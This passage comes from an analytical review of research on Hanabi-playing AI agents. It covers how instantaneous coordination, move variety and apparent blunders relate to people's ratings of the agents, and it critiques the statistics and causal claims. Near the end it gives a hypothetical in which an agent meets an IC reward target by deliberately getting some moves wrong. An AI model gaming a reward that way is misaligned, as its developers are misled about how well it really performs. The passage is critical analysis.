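IC's lead over the other measures is also less secure than it looks in the table. Without RandomBot, the correlation for the variety of move-and-reply pairs is 0.233 in the table but 0.322 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, this measure almost matches IC with only a straight-line fit.

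An agent's scores with other algorithms most clearly failed to predict how people rated it. Any-Play and Other-Play had the best of these scores among the eight agents, but people rated them poorly. This casts doubt on an assumption made by Lucas and Allen, who developed Any-Play, that people would prefer agents that play well with a wide range of other agents. Allen also co-wrote the later study. Siu and colleagues caution that the result depends on which agents are in the pool.

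The researchers were most surprised that the score people achieved with an agent predicted their ratings less well than several measures taken without people. This comparison is not quite fair, because an agent's IC or self-play score is an average over many games and is the same for everyone who plays with that agent, while the human score comes from one person's few games and depends heavily on the shuffle. A fairer comparison would use each agent's average score with all its human partners. That average might predict the ratings rather well, since people scored lower with Any-Play and Other-Play than with the off-belief agents.

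A large difference in score can accompany a clear preference. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents that averaged 476.0, 370.4 and 355.7 points. The highest scorer was the first choice of 48 people. The other two agents' scores were too close to show whether score affected preference, and the lower scorer received ten votes to the other's eight. Most of the trained Hanabi agents also had similar self-play scores, so score can explain little of why people preferred some of them.

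### What eight agents can show

For a claim about how IC relates to ratings, the sample is eight agents, or seven without RandomBot. The 241 participants produced 482 ratings, and the published p-values match a calculation that treats all 482 as independent. With that many ratings, a correlation of −0.086 has a p-value of about 0.06, as the paper reports. But everyone who played with HolmesBot contributes the same IC of 0.450, so more players would make HolmesBot's average rating more precise without adding any information about other agents with high IC.

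A flexible curve can fit seven points quite well by luck. If the agents' average ratings had nothing to do with IC, a straight line would still typically account for about a sixth of the differences between those averages. A parabola, which has one more number to adjust, would account for about a third, or a quarter if it has to open downwards. IC was the only measure fitted with a curve. Siu and colleagues chose the curve because they expected that shape, which is better than trying several and keeping the best, but the comparison with measures fitted with straight lines is still uneven.

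The ratings also form an inverted U when plotted against action entropy, so a parabola would probably fit them far better than the straight line, whose correlation was only −0.086. Action entropy is 2.56 for HolmesBot, 2.65 for Any-Play, 2.73 for SmartBot, 2.74 for Other-Play, between 2.76 and 2.82 for the off-belief agents, and 2.91 for RandomBot. As it increases, the ratings start low, rise to their highest with the off-belief agents and fall sharply at RandomBot.

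The effects of the measures are also hard to separate. The three off-belief agents have the lowest IC of the competent agents and the most varied moves. They also played known playable cards more often than most of the others, and almost never discarded one. All three came from a method designed to prevent arbitrary codes. Any of these properties could be the reason people liked them. Statisticians would normally try to separate such effects by putting all the measures into one regression, but Siu and colleagues found the measures too closely correlated to give stable results. They had to choose from agents others had built, so they could not vary one property at a time.

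Adding new agents would therefore improve a replication more than adding participants. Ideally, the agents would differ in instantaneous coordination but score similarly and make obvious mistakes at similar rates. Siu and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in January 2025, and later studies of human play in Hanabi have mostly used other measures.

### HolmesBot, SmartBot and the off-belief agents

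HolmesBot follows hand-written rules to hint at playable and valuable cards, infer what it can about its own hand, and use up bombs on uncertain plays. A person can easily guess what a hint at a playable card means. If HolmesBot usually responds to such a hint by playing the card, its moves will depend closely on its partner's moves, even though the hints have no private meaning.

HolmesBot plays much worse with other agents than with a copy of itself, averaging 6.2 points compared with 20.7. Its games are also usually short, probably because it runs out of bombs. People may have rated it poorly because it kept gambling and losing. Any-Play, by contrast, had some of the longest games and one of the best scores with unfamiliar machines. The two agents that support the claim about high IC may therefore have failed for unrelated reasons.

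SmartBot and Other-Play have almost the same IC, at 0.370 and 0.357, and similar teamwork ratings according to one of the paper's descriptions, which fits the curve. But people who compared the two agents directly in a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues preferred SmartBot and said they understood it better. The 0.013 difference in IC is unlikely to explain these results. Because the curve peaks at about 0.23, it would predict slightly higher ratings for Other-Play.

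The three off-belief agents provide another comparison because they share a training method. IC doubles from 0.163 at level 1 to 0.329 at level 4, but people rated all three agents highly. Level 4's IC is closer to Other-Play's than to level 2's, though its ratings resemble level 2's. This does not contradict a shallow parabolic relationship between IC and ratings, but it suggests that IC matters less than how an agent learned its signals.

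To test whether people fail to understand agents with high IC, the researchers would have to compare IC with people's understanding of the agents. Their questionnaires included two items on understanding, the statement "I understand the bot's intentions" and the final question about which agent people understood better. The published correlations use only the combined teamwork rating, so the paper shows that IC is related to how much people liked an agent but doesn't show whether it is related to how well they understood it.

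Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires that separate some of these opinions. One measures how capable and cooperative a partner seems during a single task, and the other measures whether the person feels part of a team. They based the first questionnaire on eight qualities of a good partner, with making one's intentions visible and behaving predictably listed separately. In three studies with 409 people, both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones.

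### Moves that look like blunders

Siu and colleagues also suggest that people may rate an agent poorly because it does something that looks plainly wrong. To measure this, they used the concept of dominance from game theory. A move is dominated if some other available move gives a better result whatever the other player does, and it is dominant if no alternative is better. They considered only the immediate result of a move, since people can judge that without planning far ahead.

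The study counted three kinds of move. Discarding a card known to be playable is dominated because the agent could have played it for a point. Playing a card known to be unplayable is dominated because it loses a bomb and gains nothing. Playing a card known to be playable is weakly dominant because it earns a point at once, although another move may be just as good or prove better later.

Players' use of the "questionable" button gives this explanation some direct support. Of the agents' discards that players marked as questionable, 13% were of cards known to be playable, and 43% of the plays they marked were of cards known to be unplayable. Such moves made up about 1% or less of moves in most agents' games with other machines, so people clearly noticed them.

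However, most of the moves people questioned, including 87% of the discards and 57% of the plays, were not obvious blunders of these kinds. They may have been ordinary mistakes, or sensible moves that the player did not follow. The paper also gives no figures for presses after hints, although unreadable hints are what we would expect if the claim about private coordination were true.

The correlations with the ratings are harder to interpret. Without RandomBot, the fitted line implies that the teamwork rating falls by nine points for every additional 1% of turns on which an agent discards a known playable card. The researchers describe the discards as the cause of this drop. However, no agent other than RandomBot made such discards on more than 0.5% of its turns, so an extra 1% is twice the range of the data. Over that range, the line falls by about four and a half points. It is much less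 steep when RandomBot is included.

Playing known unplayable cards was positively correlated with ratings when RandomBot was included, probably because RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so quickly that they seldom have time to learn that a card is unplayable and then play it. When the researchers removed both agents, the correlation became −0.155, with a p-value of 0.003. They call this significant, but it is right at the edge of their corrected threshold, and they left out HolmesBot only for this calculation.

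Siu and colleagues suggest that such plays may help explain why people disliked Any-Play and Other-Play. In games with machines, both agents made them on 1.2% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for the off-belief agents of levels 2 and 4. If an agent has 30 turns in a game, that difference is one extra blunder in about 17 games, and each person played only four games with an agent. The difference in machine-only games is therefore far too small to explain the ratings. The agents could have blundered more often with people, whose hints they were less used to, but the paper does not report these moves by agent for the human games.

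The records of those games could help to separate blunders from unreadable signals. Let $d_{ij}$ be the number of dominated moves that player $i$ saw from agent $j$. Researchers could then fit

$$\mathrm{rating}_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta\,d_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is a separate starting level for each agent, and $\beta$ is the change in rating for each dominated move. Because $\beta$ comes from comparing people who played with the same agent, differences in IC, training and convention between agents would drop out. A strongly negative $\beta$ would support the explanation by blunders. It would not be conclusive, since a player's own unclear hints might provoke the blunders and lower the score.

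A sound move can also look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues mention Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Observers first thought it was a mistake, but later came to see it as the move that won the game. Similarly, a Hanabi agent may know that it holds a playable red 2 and see that its partner is about to play another red 2. The agent may reasonably discard its own copy to recover a hint token, but the partner cannot see their own hand, so they see only a useful card being thrown away.

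This differs from a private code, because the person knows what the agent did but not why it made sense. Siu and colleagues worry that such moves could destroy a teammate's trust. They suggest either training agents to avoid moves that only look bad, or warning people about these moves beforehand and explaining the reasons for them. An agent that avoided them would lose some points whenever the odd-looking move was the best one.

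### Using IC as a training reward

Siu and colleagues describe the correlations between their measures and people's preferences as weak to moderate. They doubt that anyone will find a general-purpose reward that makes agents good teammates, since they did not find one even for a game as restricted as Hanabi. They did not record participants' ages, cultural backgrounds or experience with AI, so they could not test whether different groups prefer different agents. They added HolmesBot and Other-Play to the experiment late, and these two received fewer ratings than most agents.

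The researchers expect some of their measures to carry over to new tasks better than others. People in most settings want good results and dislike obvious errors. Varied moves seem to be welcome in Hanabi, but someone working beside a factory machine may want it to do the same thing every time. The researchers are particularly unsure about instantaneous coordination, because the best value probably depends on the task and the agent's strategy.

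In its main text, the paper recommends that developers address this with a reward that blends scores with the other measures, including IC. But its appendix says it is unclear how IC could serve as a reward at all.

The two-hint code shows why the doubt is justified. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for keeping its IC at 0.23 nats, roughly where the peak seems to be. An agent that always follows the red-and-yellow code has an IC of 0.69 nats, which is too high, but it can reach the target by following the code on about 83% of turns and getting the rest wrong. The code would be just as arbitrary, and the agent would also be unreliable.

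### Measures taken in games with people

A measure based on games that people had played might predict human opinions better. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) introduced one such measure, of how much the members of a human-AI team depend on each other's actions. Its questionnaire covered separately whether the agent responded to the person's attempts to cooperate and whether it made attempts of its own, a distinction that instantaneous coordination does not capture.

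Fukushima and colleagues directly measured what people did after an agent's hint. They analysed 2,040 older Hanabi games between 228 people and three hand-written agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives hints that convey a lot of information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular next move from the person. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as suggestions to play or discard.

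When people played a card on their next move after a hint, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, 8.3% with Intentional and 7.6% with Full. Yet across the whole hand, Outer's hints ruled out the most possibilities. People evidently did better with hints that suggested a good move than with hints that contained more information.

These are the immediate replies that go into IC, but the failure rate also takes account of whether the reply was right.

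People's plays also beat the literal odds by different amounts depending on the AI teammate. The convention gap was 24.1 percentage points with Full, 20.2 with Intentional and 6.2 with Outer. Two people made more than half of the plays, but the difference does not depend on them. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

A large gap does not prove that a person understood the agent's intentions, since they may have learned only that playing the last card it pointed out usually works. Fukushima and colleagues also did not compare the gap with people's opinions of the agents, so whether the gap predicts preferences better than IC is untested.
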